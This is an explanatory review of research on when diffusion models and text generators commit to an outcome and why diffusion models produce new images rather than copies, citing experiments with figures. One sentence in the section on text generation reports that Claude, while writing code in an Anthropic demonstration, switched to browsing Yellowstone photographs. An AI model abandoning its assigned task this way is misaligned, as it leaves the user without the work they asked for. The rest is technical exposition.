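where a grows as the noise falls and h measures how lopsided the two classes are. If h = 0, one peak divides evenly into two, which is the pitchfork again. Otherwise the peak drifts towards one class and becomes it, and the second class appears later as a separate peak, when 4a³ = 27bh². This is a fold. A mere 54-to-46 imbalance between the classes corresponds to an h of 0.08.

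According to *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), folds are the general case and the symmetric pitchfork is an exception. In *A Theory of Speciation in Generative Diffusion Models on Compact Riemannian Manifolds*, Marta and Causin (2026) found folds, pitchforks and successive splits for data that lie on a sphere. The cooling magnet is therefore a special case, because its directions are perfectly equivalent. In real data the alternatives are unequal from the start, so "symmetry breaking" is a loose name for what happens.

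Khilar also measured commitment in a trained model, NVIDIA's EDM, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Khilar paused 320 images at 12 noise levels each and restarted every paused image 12 times with fresh noise. A choice counted as settled at a given noise level if at least 11 of the 12 restarts agreed with the image's own outcome at that level and all lower ones. The choice between vehicle and animal settled earlier than the exact class, at 1.75 to 2.5 times the noise level. The patch calculation also suggests that broad features settle first.

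Khilar's comparison with the training data helps show where the timing comes from. For a perfectly trained model, the chance that a half-finished image ends as a horse equals the chance that a real photograph that looks identical after noise is added shows a horse. EDM's commitments matched those of the data, except that the model produced some classes too often and others too rarely. Once Khilar reweighted the data to the model's class proportions, the remaining differences were no larger than those between two halves of the data. An older model, DDPM, committed about 20 per cent too late even after accounting for its class proportions. The test detects only differences along the axis between classes, so it would miss errors of texture or style. Within that limit, the data and the noise explain when EDM commits, with no detectable effect from its architecture.

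### Why long waves grow first

In Ambrogioni's example, a random tint of green at the bottom of an image can spread to the rest and become a forest. How such a fluctuation spreads depends on the network's architecture.

In the March 2026 paper on pattern formation, Ambrogioni considers small departures from a plain mid-grey image. With the exact score of the training set, the first departures to grow would follow the directions in which the training images vary most. When the training images have little in common, these directions are close to the individual images. A convolutional network with a small field of view lacks the connections to single out one picture that spans the whole grid. It is also translation-equivariant, meaning that if the input shifts sideways, the output shifts by the same amount.

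Equivariance has a strong consequence. A linear operation that treats every position alike cannot turn a sine wave into a wave of another length. Each wave must therefore grow or fade on its own. If every pixel's update depends on a square patch around it, the growth rate of a wave is

½ − 1/σ² + (α²/σ⁴) · S

where S adds up the wave's values across the patch, relative to its value at the centre. For a 5×5 patch and a uniform change of tone, all 25 pixels agree and S = 25. A wave 80 pixels long has S = 24.8, and one 20 pixels long has S = 22.6. For a wave exactly 5 pixels long, the crests and troughs inside the patch cancel and S = 0. As the noise falls, the uniform tone becomes unstable first, and a band of long waves follows closely. Physicists call the approach to this point mode softening, because the force that restores a long wave to flat grey weakens before it reverses.

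Ambrogioni first looked for softening, a weakening of the restoring force on long waves, in a model that needs no training. The model fills an 80×80 grid using ten permitted 5×5 patterns. All-black and all-white patches share 90 per cent of the probability, and eight irregular patches share the rest. Generation started from static, with almost no agreement between neighbouring pixels. Large patches of one colour then formed quickly, at about the stage when the restoring force was weakest. Long waves did not soften in a comparison model whose two patterns covered the entire grid instead of local patches, which ties the softening to locality. The agreement in timing is rougher, since the plots mark an approximate critical time of 3.26 where the exact formula gives 3.91, and both values belong to a simpler model that has only the two uniform patches.

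A small convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28×28 pictures of clothing, gave similar curves whether the pictures were greyscale or pure black and white. So did EDM2, a large pretrained ImageNet model, in eight runs at 64×64 pixels. Neither network satisfies the theory exactly. The first treats the borders of the image differently from its middle, and EDM2 includes attention, so it is not local. Because of how EDM2 adds noise, its restoring force is weak for waves of every length at very high noise. The relevant sign is therefore that the force is much weaker for long waves than for short ones when patterns begin to form. Ambrogioni presents both results as qualitative comparisons.

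### Predicting the size of the first patterns

A numerical prediction is a stricter test of the theory than a resemblance between curves. As the model approaches the instability, fluctuations take longer to settle, roughly a time 1/|r|, while the noise keeps falling on schedule. Eventually they settle too slowly to keep up with this change, and the distance over which pixels agree at that moment sets the size of the seeds from which larger patches grow. Physicists call this reasoning Kibble–Zurek theory and apply it to the early universe and to materials cooled quickly through a transition. It predicts that the seed length grows as the fourth root of the slowdown, so a crossing ten times slower gives seeds 1.78 times longer.

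Ambrogioni tested this on a 128×128 grid with only the two uniform patches, running 64 simulations at each of three speeds. Lengths are in pixels.

| Slowdown relative to normal sampling | Predicted seed length | Measured seed length | 95% interval of the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 times | 9.02 | 9.02 | 8.25 to 9.91 |
| 25,000 times | 11.34 | 10.09 | 9.25 to 11.26 |
| 100,000 times | 16.04 | 15.64 | 13.64 to 19.01 |

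The middle prediction falls just outside its interval. A simplified linear simulation with the same random noise came out almost as short, at 10.21, so most of that gap is probably due to chance. The predictions use no parameters fitted to the simulations, so the agreement is impressive for this model.

However, these conditions are far from those of ordinary image generation. Besides the slowdown, the random noise had 25,000 times less variance than in normal sampling. When Ambrogioni made the variance a hundred times larger, still 250 times below normal, the measured length at the fastest speed dropped to 6.10, against a predicted 9.02. At normal speed and noise, a rule for the patches' later growth, fitted to the early part of a run, missed the squared patch size in the later part by 22 to 200 per cent. The seed formula therefore explains how the patch model behaves when slowed down, but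 it has not been shown to work for ordinary image generation.

### Does guidance work best at the instability?

If small pushes grow near the instability, guidance should have more effect there than elsewhere. Ambrogioni tested this on EDM2 with short pulses of strong guidance towards a class. One condition placed the pulse where the estimated softening of long waves peaked, using a single noise level for all classes. The other placed a pulse of equal strength and width at a random noise level. Each condition had 40 samples from each of ten ImageNet classes. An image classifier, DINOv2, scored how well each image matched its class, and pulses at the estimated critical level scored higher for almost every class.

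The weak point is the control, because most of its random pulses arrived when there was hardly any image to steer. It drew the centre of each pulse uniformly from noise levels between σ = 0.002 and σ = 80. Half of those centres lie above σ = 40, where the noise is some forty times larger than the difference between mid-grey and white, and nearly 99 per cent lie above σ = 1. By contrast, the sampler takes about 40 per cent of its steps below σ = 1.

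The pulses at high noise may also have delivered less guidance. In the 64-step schedule that Ambrogioni used to analyse EDM2, neighbouring steps are about 3.8 apart near σ = 40 and 0.6 apart near σ = 5, so a pulse of fixed width covers roughly six times as many steps at the lower level. A narrow pulse at high noise could even fall between two steps and do nothing. According to the paper's supplement, equal width does not guarantee equal exposure, and finding the best moment would require a scan across noise levels. The experiment shows that guidance near the estimated critical level works better than guidance given mostly at extreme noise, but it cannot show that the critical level is better than nearby levels or that softening is the reason.

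A scan of this kind exists for another model, DiT-XL, a transformer trained on ImageNet. In *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a time scale where t = 1 is pure noise and t = 0 is a clean image. They supplied the class label only during a window of length 0.1 and moved the window along the whole process, with 500 samples at each position. The images matched their class best when the window began near t = 0.4, and less well when it came early or late in the process.

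### When distant parts of the image matter

Ambrogioni identifies further limits to the theory of long waves. Because the images are finite and the process never reaches equilibrium, the change is a rapid crossover without the infinite correlation length of a true phase transition. The paper does not test latent diffusion models, which denoise a compressed code of the image instead of its pixels and may behave differently.

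Zhang and colleagues studied two latent models built on transformers, DiT-XL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. They tested whether an image commits to its content at the same time as the network needs information from distant parts of the image, but did not look for soft waves. The surrounding snout may be enough to restore a dog's nose from light noise. When the picture could still become either a dog or a cat, a patch of fur helps little, and the network has to combine evidence from the whole image. Zhang and colleagues call this failure of local denoising a nonlocality transition.

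To detect it, they limited attention in the trained networks so that each image patch could draw only on patches within a set distance, and compared the resulting score with the original. They also compared the scores with and without the class label or prompt. Both differences were largest around t = 0.2 in DiT-XL and were concentrated close to t = 1 in Stable Diffusion 3.

A large difference in the score need not change the finished image, so they also varied the attention during sampling. With restricted attention throughout, DiT-XL produced a patchwork of small dogs that merged into one another. With full attention only between t = 0.2 and 0.7, it produced a far more coherent dog than with full attention only outside that range. In a scan of different periods, full attention worked best when centred near t = 0.4, about the same point as in the class-label scan. In a third test, they added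 noise to a clean image and denoised it without a label. The class began to change abruptly once the noise passed t ≈ 0.5, while the average error per pixel rose smoothly.

For DiT-XL, the score differences peak at 0.2, while the tests on finished images point to a value between 0.4 and 0.5. Zhang and colleagues interpret this gap as a sign that the network inefficiently uses the label and distant context at stages where it needs neither. Part of the gap may come from the measure. The score difference equals the difference between the two running estimates of the clean image multiplied by α/σ², so the same difference between estimates produces a larger score difference at low noise. Restricting attention also doesn't fully block distant context, because information can still travel far through several layers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that two models are too few to establish a general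 rule.

Much the same team then looked for a reason why the two should coincide. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation*, divide an image into a small patch A, its surroundings B and everything else, C. The conditional mutual information I(A; C | B) measures how much C adds to what B already reveals about A. When it is near zero, local denoising works. Their central assumption is that the image's class, S, explains at least a fixed fraction f of this remaining link:

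I(A; C | B, S) ≤ (1 − f) · I(A; C | B)

In a dataset of zebras and leopards, for instance, stripes in one corner predict stripes in the opposite corner because both come from a zebra. Under light noise, a patch's surroundings are enough to identify the animal, so distant regions add little. Under very heavy noise, even the whole image is not enough. Distant regions help only between those two stages, when the whole image identifies the animal but the surroundings alone do not. From the assumption, Liu and colleagues prove that local denoising can fail only during the period in which the image commits to a class.

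The theorem covers any generative process, including text generation, but it shows only that one period lies within the other, and the period of commitment could be much longer. Liu and colleagues give extra conditions under which both periods shrink to a single moment as images grow, and confirm them by calculation for mixtures of Gaussian clusters. The assumption can fail if, for example, the label is the total number of objects in the picture. Knowing the total can strengthen the link between distant regions, since an object missing from one side must then appear on the other. The assumption looks reasonable for ordinary subjects, and a measurement on Stable Diffusion 3 supports it. Cutting off distant context changed the network's predictions less on average when the network had a description of the image.

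## Why diffusion models produce new images instead of copies

Even once it is settled that a generated picture will show a dog, the picture could still turn out to be a copy of one particular dog in the training set. A network that met its training objective perfectly would produce only copies of its training images. Diffusion models therefore produce new images only because the network falls short of that objective, and researchers disagree about why its errors lead to sensible pictures. The main explanations involve the architecture, the statistics of the training images and the length of training.

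### What a perfectly trained network would do

The best estimate is the average of the clean images that could lie under the noise. In training, the only candidates are the n images of the training set, x₁ to xₙ, so for a noisy image x it is

x̂₀ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The weights add up to 1, and each wᵢ is proportional to exp(−‖x − αxᵢ‖² / 2σ²). Here ‖x − αxᵢ‖² is the squared difference between the noisy image and a faded copy of training image i, summed over all pixels. The earlier formula for a one-pixel image, tanh(αx/σ²), is this average for a training set of one black and one white pixel.

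As the noise falls, the weight concentrates on the nearest training image. Suppose only two training images have significant weight, and their squared distances from x differ by 2. At σ² = 1 the nearer one has 73 per cent of the weight, and at σ² = 0.1 it has more than 99.99 per cent. Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, describe a feedback loop in which moving closer to a training image increases that image's weight, which pulls the noisy image closer still. By the end of denoising, one training image has all the weight, and the output is a copy of it.

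*Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) shows that trained networks behave differently from the exact formula. The researchers added a little noise to CIFAR-10 photographs that were not in the training set. A trained network removed the noise and returned much the same photograph, whereas the exact formula replaced it with the nearest training image. Under heavy noise the two gave similar results. Commercial systems do sometimes copy, though not every time, as the exact formula would. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which Stable Diffusion and DALL·E reproduced some of their training images.

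### The collapse time

Biroli and colleagues worked out when a perfectly trained model would start to converge on a single training image. Each training image can be pictured as surrounded by a cloud of its noisy versions. Under heavy noise the clouds overlap, so a noisy image could have come from many of them. As the noise falls, the clouds shrink and separate. The collapse time, t_C, is the point at which the volumes of the n clouds add up to only the volume of the noisy data as a whole. *Steering Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models by Breaking Detailed Balance* (2026) also explains the collapse by comparing volumes in this way, using entropy to measure them.

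In symbols, let d be the number of values in an image and s(t) the entropy of the noisy data per value. The collapse time satisfies

s(t_C) = (ln n)/d + ½ + ½ ln(2πσ²)

The right-hand side is the entropy of n separate clouds with noise variance σ². For the simplest possible data, in which every value is an independent draw from a bell curve of variance 1, the solution is

t_C = −½ ln(1 − n^(−2/d))

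on the clock where the signal shrinks as e^(−t). Take 50,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels, so that d = 3,072. The collapse time is then 2.48, when the signal supplies only 0.7 per cent of the variance, so the model would start copying near the beginning of generation. Postponing the collapse to t = 0.5 would take about 10³⁰⁶ images. The pixels of real photographs are correlated, which makes the requirement less extreme, but it still grows exponentially with dimension. No realistic amount of data would stop a perfectly trained model from copying.

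### Matching patches instead of whole images

Kamb and Ganguli kept the training objective and derived the best denoiser under two restrictions that convolutional layers impose. The first is locality, which means that a pixel's update may depend only on a patch around it. The second is translation equivariance, which means that the network has no information about where in the image a patch lies.

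With equivariance alone, the average runs over the training images and all their shifted versions, so the model can produce a shifted training image and nothing else. Locality alone gives each pixel its own set of weights, which depend on how well the patch around it matches the same region of each training image. Two distant pixels can then follow different training images. With both restrictions, a pixel can follow a patch from anywhere in any training image:

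x̂₀ at pixel q = sum over all training patches p of w_p · (central pixel of p)

Each w_p is proportional to exp(−‖patch around q − αp‖² / 2σ²), and the weights again sum to 1. The feedback loop now pulls each patch separately. Kamb and Ganguli prove that if the process settles, every pixel ends up with exactly the value at the centre of the training patch that its surroundings most resemble. They call the result a patch mosaic. Neighbouring patches have to be roughly compatible because they overlap, but distant patches don't have to be.

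A ring of six pixels is small enough to work by hand. The training set has two images, all black (−1) and all white (+1), and a patch is a pixel with its two neighbours. The local estimate for a pixel is tanh(αS/σ²), where S is the sum of the three noisy values in its patch. A denoiser without the restriction uses the sum of all six. Late in denoising, at α = 0.9 and σ² = 0.19, one set of noisy values gives these estimates:

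| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy value | 1.2 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.9 | 0.4 |
| Sum with both neighbours | 2.1 | 1.5 | −0.3 | −1.7 | −1.1 | 0.7 |
| Estimate from three pixels | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.89 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Estimate from all six pixels | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The unrestricted denoiser moves toward the all-white training image, while the local one moves toward a half-white, half-black ring that is not in the training set. In a finished ring, each pixel must share its colour with at least one neighbour, because otherwise the patch of the opposite colour would match better. Of the 64 possible rings, 20 meet this condition, and 18 of those are new. On a ring of 30 pixels, 1,860,500 patterns meet it, still from two training images.

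### How well the theory predicts real outputs

The theory predicts individual images, which makes it easy to test. Kamb and Ganguli started the theory's formula and a trained network from the same random noise, used a deterministic sampler for both, and compared the finished images using r², where 1 is perfect agreement. For the best version of the theory on each dataset, the median r² was 0.95 on CIFAR-10, 0.94 on Fashion-MNIST, 0.94 on the handwritten digits of MNIST and 0.96 on the celebrity faces of CelebA.

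The theory does not predict the width of the patches, so Kamb and Ganguli calibrated it on the trained networks. The width starts large and shrinks as denoising proceeds, falling below about five pixels in roughly the last third of the process. Once the patches are this small, one side of the picture can develop into a leg regardless of how many legs have formed elsewhere. This explains why their clothing model sometimes produced trousers with three legs, a familiar kind of fault in image generators. The formula produced the same three legs when it started from the same static.

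Equivariance held less generally than locality. Most convolutional networks surround an image with zeros, which lets them detect the edge from nearby patches. When Kamb and Ganguli joined opposite edges instead, networks trained on MNIST produced something closer to a texture than to digits. On CelebA, a U-Net matched the version of the theory in which patches keep their original position. A U-Net shrinks and re-enlarges the image internally, so any part of the input can affect any output pixel, and eyes and mouths occur in much the same places in every CelebA portrait. They also tested a ResNet, which could use at most a 17×17 area of the 32×32 image for each output pixel, and it matched the version without positions better.

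The theory fits considerably less well when the network has attention. For a U-Net with attention layers trained on CIFAR-10, the theory's median r² was 0.77 over 100 images, compared with 0.48 for the exact formula that copies whole images. In the largest group of outputs, the network appeared to have formed a coherent object out of the mosaic that the theory predicted, often with a smoother background. This resembles the earlier DiT-XL experiment, in which restricting attention left a patchwork of small, merging dogs.

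Niedoba and colleagues developed a similar account at the same time in *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*. They combine many local denoisers to imitate a network, without requiring equivariance.

### Does locality come from the images?

Transformers also produce new images, although their attention layers can connect any two patches. A U-Net can also use the whole picture, but it often relies on a small neighbourhood. Lukoianov and colleagues therefore argue that this locality comes from the training images.

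Their argument starts from the best linear denoiser, the Wiener filter, which depends only on how pixels vary together across the dataset. It splits a noisy image into the directions along which the training images vary, and keeps a fraction λ/(λ + σ²) of each, where λ is the variance in that direction. When the noise variance σ² is 1, a direction with variance 9 keeps 90 per cent of its strength, and one with variance 0.1 keeps 9 per cent. In varied photographs, the high-variance directions are broad, gradual changes in tone. Only these survive heavy noise, so the filter averages over a wide area, which shrinks as the noise falls. The filter thus reproduces the shrinking patches that Kamb and Ganguli had to measure. *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (2026), a robotics paper, proves that the best denoiser is local for Gaussian signals whose statistics are the same everywhere and whose power falls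 with frequency as a power law.

Lukoianov and colleagues then measured how strongly each input pixel affects the central output pixel. On CIFAR-10, a U-Net, a diffusion transformer and the Wiener filter had similar areas of influence. On CelebA-HQ, a set of centred portraits, the areas had complicated shapes that varied with the pixel's position and followed correlations such as the one between the two eyes.

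Their most direct evidence comes from altering the data. They added a faint letter W to every CIFAR-10 picture, in a random colour each time, and trained a new U-Net from scratch. At low noise, the area of influence took the shape of a W. The type of network was the same, so the W shape must have come from the data.

They also compared several formulas with a trained U-Net from which they had removed the attention layers. The r² is an average over 128 images, and a negative value means the formula did worse than a constant guess.

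| Prediction | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact formula (copies training images) | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Kamb and Ganguli's patches | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Niedoba and colleagues' patches | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Patches derived from the data statistics | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| A second U-Net trained from another random start | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

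The 0.30 for Kamb and Ganguli's theory on CIFAR-10 is far below the 0.95 they reported. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the networks differ and one figure is an average and the other a median. Still, the gap suggests the close match may hold only for small networks. The data-based patches do best on all three datasets, but on MNIST they explain about half as much as a second network does. For these patches, Lukoianov and colleagues treat the area of influence as the same for every input image, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption.

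In the revised version of their paper, Lukoianov and colleagues conclude that an architecture's main role is to capture locality already present in the data. The ResNet's 17×17 limit shows that an architecture can also rule out some patterns. Pixel correlations explain which neighbourhood a network would use if it learned only the broad statistics of its data. A more serious gap is that they do not explain why it stops at those statistics, since the exact copying formula uses the same images as the Wiener filter.

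### Does training stop before copying begins?

Bonnaire and colleagues offer a reason for that. They trained U-Nets on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale faces and regularly checked output quality and the share of copies. They counted an output as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

For a network with 4 million weights, image quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training faces. Copies appeared only after about 300 steps per training face, which is roughly 300,000 steps for 1,000 faces and 3 million for 10,000. Between these two points, the network produced good faces that were not copies. By these figures, copying would begin before quality levelled off if there were fewer than about 330 training faces.

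Bonnaire and colleagues found that the number of training steps before copying began was proportional to the number of images, even when they used the whole training set at every step. In that setup, every network had processed each of its images equally often after a given number of steps, so copying didn't start later with more faces merely because the network processed each one less often.

Bonnaire and colleagues attribute the delay to the shape of the function the network has to learn. At low noise, the exact score of a finite training set is jagged, since it points towards a different training image in each small region. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first, and the smooth part of this score is close to the score of faces in general. The researchers calculated the learning speeds for a simplified network whose first layer stays fixed, and found two separate groups, a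 fast one that improves the model on all images and a slow one that fits the particular training set.

Wider networks reached both stages sooner. If the training set is large enough relative to the network, the network lacks the capacity to memorise it and should never begin copying. Bonnaire and colleagues call this architectural regularisation. Their experiments covered only networks of 1 to 16 million weights, and most experiments used stochastic gradient descent with momentum instead of Adam, the more common training method. With Adam, the same two time scales appeared on artificial data after far fewer steps.

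### What separates the explanations

The U-Nets in these experiments first produced new faces and later copied training images, with no change to their architecture or data. The length of training therefore determines whether such a network copies, at least for small datasets. Unlike the patch formulas, training length does not predict which new image a given sample of static will produce. The W experiment shows that a network's area of influence depends on its training data, but it did not measure copying.

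Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, combine the patch theory with the training account. They compared local patch models with attention U-Nets and diffusion transformers throughout training. The agreement peaked at an r² of about 0.9 after 10 to 30 passes through the data, then slowly declined. Copying could cause such a decline, but so could learning real long-range structure. In the early phase, networks trained on two sets with no images in common produced nearly identical pictures from the same starting noise, which copying could not explain. Transformers have no built-in locality, so their match with the local models is evidence that architecture is not the only source of locality, and it is consistent with the view that networks learn local statistics first. A convolutional network with a narrow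 receptive field can use only nearby pixels, which may be why the patch theory still fits such networks when they are fully trained.

Hunt and colleagues also derive a condition for when a patch model copies. Let I be the mutual information between a noisy patch and the image it came from, measured in natural units. The model memorises if

I > ln n

and produces new images otherwise. For 50,000 images the threshold is 10.8 natural units, or 15.6 bits. A patch that carries more information than this is enough to single out one training image. When the patch is the whole image, the condition gives the collapse time of Biroli and colleagues.

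Larger and cleaner patches carry more information, so each noise level has a critical patch width, which shrinks as the noise falls. In one demonstration with noise as strong as the signal, 7×7 pixel patches worked best. Patches of 5×5 pixels denoised poorly, while 15×15 patches restored a training image perfectly but failed on a new one. A good model has to use patches close to the critical width throughout generation, and the trained networks' patches shrink in roughly this way.

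The amount of data required depends on how quickly fine detail fades in the images. If power falls as the inverse square of spatial frequency, the required number of images, n, does not grow with image size. In real photographs the exponent differs slightly from 2, by an amount ε of 0.1 to 0.3, and ln n has to grow as the image width to the power ε. With ε = 0.2, making images 32 times wider doubles ln n, so a dataset of 50,000 images would have to grow to 2.5 billion. This is still far fewer than a model that compares whole images would need. The theory covers only restrictions on information, and Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out other tendencies of trained networks, such as a bias toward linear functions.

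*How Do DiTs Denoise?* (2026) treats the patch theories as variants of one design for diffusion transformers, in which one component gathers context and another predicts the clean patch from it. The variants differ mainly in how they choose the context, for example by using a trained network's measured sensitivity or the covariance of the data. The paper also proves that if each pixel in Gaussian data depends directly only on its neighbours, the error from ignoring context beyond a given radius has an upper bound that falls exponentially as the radius grows.

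### Images made of discrete values

Some diffusion models work with a fixed set of K symbols instead of continuous brightness. In the uniform type, the forward process keeps each symbol with probability α and otherwise replaces it with a random one. Bechara, Neogi and colleagues (2026), in *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion*, derive the best local and equivariant denoiser for this case. It again averages over training patches, but the weight depends on the number of mismatched symbols, h:

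w is proportional to exp(−βh), with β = ln(1 + αK/(1 − α))

With two symbols, each mismatch divides a patch's weight by 3 at α = 0.5 and by 19 at α = 0.9. On CIFAR-10 reduced to eight symbols, with 5,000 training images, the formula and a trained network gave the same most likely symbol 92 per cent of the time for 3×3 patches, 89 per cent for 5×5 and 82 per cent for 7×7. The formula needs similar patches in the training set, and these become rare as patches get wider because the number of possible patches grows so fast. Agreement increased with a larger training set.

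The theory works less well for masked diffusion, which hides symbols instead of scrambling them. The visible symbols are certain to be correct, so the exact formula uses only training patches that match all of them and gives no answer when no patch matches. Trained networks do not behave like this. Bechara and colleagues replaced the exact match with the weighting above and fitted β to each network, which improved the predictions in eight of nine settings. Because β is fitted afterwards, this describes the networks' behavior without deriving it from the two restrictions.

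### How agreement spreads across an image

The patch formula adds up a huge number of terms. In *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*, Neogi and Iqbal (2026) ask whether a simpler equation describes the result at large distances. They use effective field theory, a method from physics for leaving out small-scale details that have little effect on larger scales. Near the start of denoising, this method reduces the patch formula to the equation for heat spreading through a metal plate. Agreement between pixels should spread in the same way, so the correlation at distance r depends only on r²/α², where α² is the signal variance, and the same correlation at twice the distance requires four times the variance.

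Neogi and Iqbal tested this on a convolutional network trained on one all-black and one all-white image, and then on MNIST. When they plotted the correlations against r²/α², the curves from different times coincided, except at very short distances and, for MNIST, at very long ones. In Ambrogioni's account of mode softening, long waves grow first at these scales.

The rate of spreading is a harder test of the theory, which predicts a spreading constant D of 25 for 5×5 patches. Neogi and Iqbal get about 25 by setting the slope of the measured curve equal to 1/(2D). However, their formula for the correlation implies a slope of 1/(4D), which would make the measured value about 12.5. The theory gives the right order of magnitude in either case, but it closely matches the measurement only if 1/(2D) is correct.

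Later in denoising, the heat equation stops applying. Each pixel's value then moves towards the value at the centre of its nearest training patch, and agreement between distant pixels stops growing. In the black-and-white example, the distance over which pixels agree is proportional to the patch width. The change between the two stages is gradual, and Neogi and Iqbal do not consider it a phase transition in the usual physical sense.

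## How a text generator commits within a few words

Text generators can also settle on an outcome abruptly. In an Anthropic demonstration, Claude was using a computer to write code when it switched to browsing photographs of Yellowstone National Park. *Blink of an eye* gives this as an example of a critical window, a short stretch of generation that determines a feature of the final output. The paper's main theorem applies to both images and text, and extends an earlier theory for diffusion models.

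### One theorem for images and text

Li and Chen start from an experiment in which noise is added to a picture of a brown cat and the picture is then denoised with fresh randomness. With a little noise, the result is still a brown cat. With more, it can be a cat of any colour, and with a great deal, it can be any picture. At the middle noise levels, a half-finished image is already set to be a cat, but its colour is still undecided.

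Their theory treats the images as a mixture of groups and identifies two times in the noising process. At the lower one, noise has made brown cats indistinguishable from cats in general. At the upper one, noisy cats begin to overlap with other pictures. Noising a brown cat to any time between the two and then denoising it gives a random cat. For Gaussian clusters, each time is roughly the logarithm of a distance. The lower time depends on the greatest distance between brown cats and other cats, and the upper on the smallest distance between cats and everything else. The proof requires each group to consist of smooth, single-peaked (strongly log-concave) clusters, and its error bound worsens as the number of image dimensions grows.

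*Blink of an eye* removes both limits. It needs only a way to degrade an output step by step, which for ordinary text means deleting tokens from the end. For example, a model can write a new ending for a story about a cat after the end of the original is deleted. The new story will probably still be about a cat if the remaining text mentions one, but it may be about a dog if the cut falls before the first mention.

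For the theorem, let A be a group of outputs (stories about brown cats), B a larger group that contains A (all cat stories), and C everything else. Aₜ, Bₜ and Cₜ are the distributions of these outputs after t steps of degradation. The total variation distance, TV, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For a small number ε, define

T_end = the smallest t with TV(Aₜ, Bₜ) ≤ ε

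T_start = the largest t with TV(Bₜ, Cₜ) ≥ 1 − ε²

Now take outputs from A, degrade them by any t between T_end and T_start, and regenerate them. The distance between the results and B is at most

ε · (1 + max(1, W)/√2)

where W is the total weight of C divided by that of B. With ε = 0.05 and equal weights, the limit is 0.085.

The proof has two steps. First, at such a t, the remains of an A output look much like the remains of a B output, so running the same generator on both gives results that are at least as similar. Second, the remains still look unlike C, so the generator rarely ends up at C.

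The theorem assumes that each step of degradation depends only on the result of the previous step, and that the same procedure applies to every group. It describes the distribution the model has learned, so it holds even if the model has learned real text badly. It gives no information unless T_end comes before T_start, which is not guaranteed. The length of the window depends on how quickly two kinds of output become distinguishable, so it is not necessarily short.

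### How quickly the odds change

Suppose cat stories and dog stories are equally likely, and each new word is nine times as likely in a cat story as in a dog story. By Bayes' rule, each word multiplies the odds of a cat story by nine, from 1:1 to 9:1, 81:1 and 729:1. The probability of a cat story rises from 0.5 to 0.9, 0.988 and 0.999 in three words. If each word were only 1.1 times as likely in a cat story, reaching 0.999 would take 73 words.

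In real text, some words are evidence against the eventual outcome. *Blink of an eye* illustrates this with a toy model in which solving a maths problem is a random walk. A strong solver takes a correct step with probability 0.5 + Δ, and a weak one with probability 0.5 − Δ. At Δ = 0.4, the strong solver is nine times as likely as the weak one to take a correct step, and the reverse is true for a wrong step. The width of the window is proportional to 1/Δ², so halving Δ makes it four times as wide. The width doesn't depend on the length of the whole solution, so the window takes up a smaller share of a longer text and looks more sudden.

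### Measuring windows by resampling

To find a window in a real model, researchers cut a finished text at many points, generate new continuations from each, and count how often the original outcome returns. *Blink of an eye* first reports a test with known answers, in which Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, filled in five blanks in order, such as whether a pirate or a ninja jumped across a ship. The probability of repeating the same answers rose exactly where the text first identified each choice. This test is easy because the outcome is the word itself, but it confirms that the method finds a choice in the right place.

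The main experiment tested three models on 400 questions from each of seven reasoning benchmarks, with 100 continuations per cut. A critical window was any rise in probability of more than 0.5 between neighbouring cuts. On MATH, a set of competition problems, windows appeared in 42.2 per cent of solutions by Llama, 30.2 per cent by Phi-3 and 16.6 per cent by Qwen 2.5. Sampling error cannot easily explain such rises, because each probability has a standard error of at most 0.05. But the cuts came at fixed fractions of the text, so a window may cover a sentence or more.

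Solutions with a window were less accurate in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark. The gap ranged from 3 percentage points for Qwen on AQuA, a set of algebra questions, to 73 points for Llama on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions.

Part of this link is arithmetic. Suppose a model answers a question correctly nine times in ten. In a run that ends correctly, the final answer starts at a probability of 0.9, so it cannot rise by more than 0.5 unless it falls first. In a run that ends wrongly, the final answer starts at 0.1 or below and must rise by at least 0.9. Wrong answers would therefore show more windows even if sudden commitment caused no errors. A fairer test would compare right and wrong answers that started from the same probability.

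### Forking tokens

A single token can sometimes change how the rest of a text turns out. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for these "forking tokens" in answers by GPT-3.5. The model first wrote an answer by taking the most probable token each time. At every position, the researchers then tried each alternative with a probability of at least 5 per cent and generated 30 continuations from it. Analysing one answer this way required about a million tokens.

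One question required the model to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common outcome until the model wrote "Mia", the start of Mia Sara, who was born on the same date in 1967. The continuations then converged on Mia Sara, and the model wrongly placed her in a film. Some forks were less obvious. In a maths problem, the most likely answer depended on whether the next token was an opening bracket or the word "by".

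A statistical test found at least one abrupt change in 63 per cent of answers to a letter-joining puzzle and 43 per cent of answers to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The figure was about 30 per cent for two sets of maths problems and a set of trivia questions, 7 per cent for short stories and zero for questions about coin flips.

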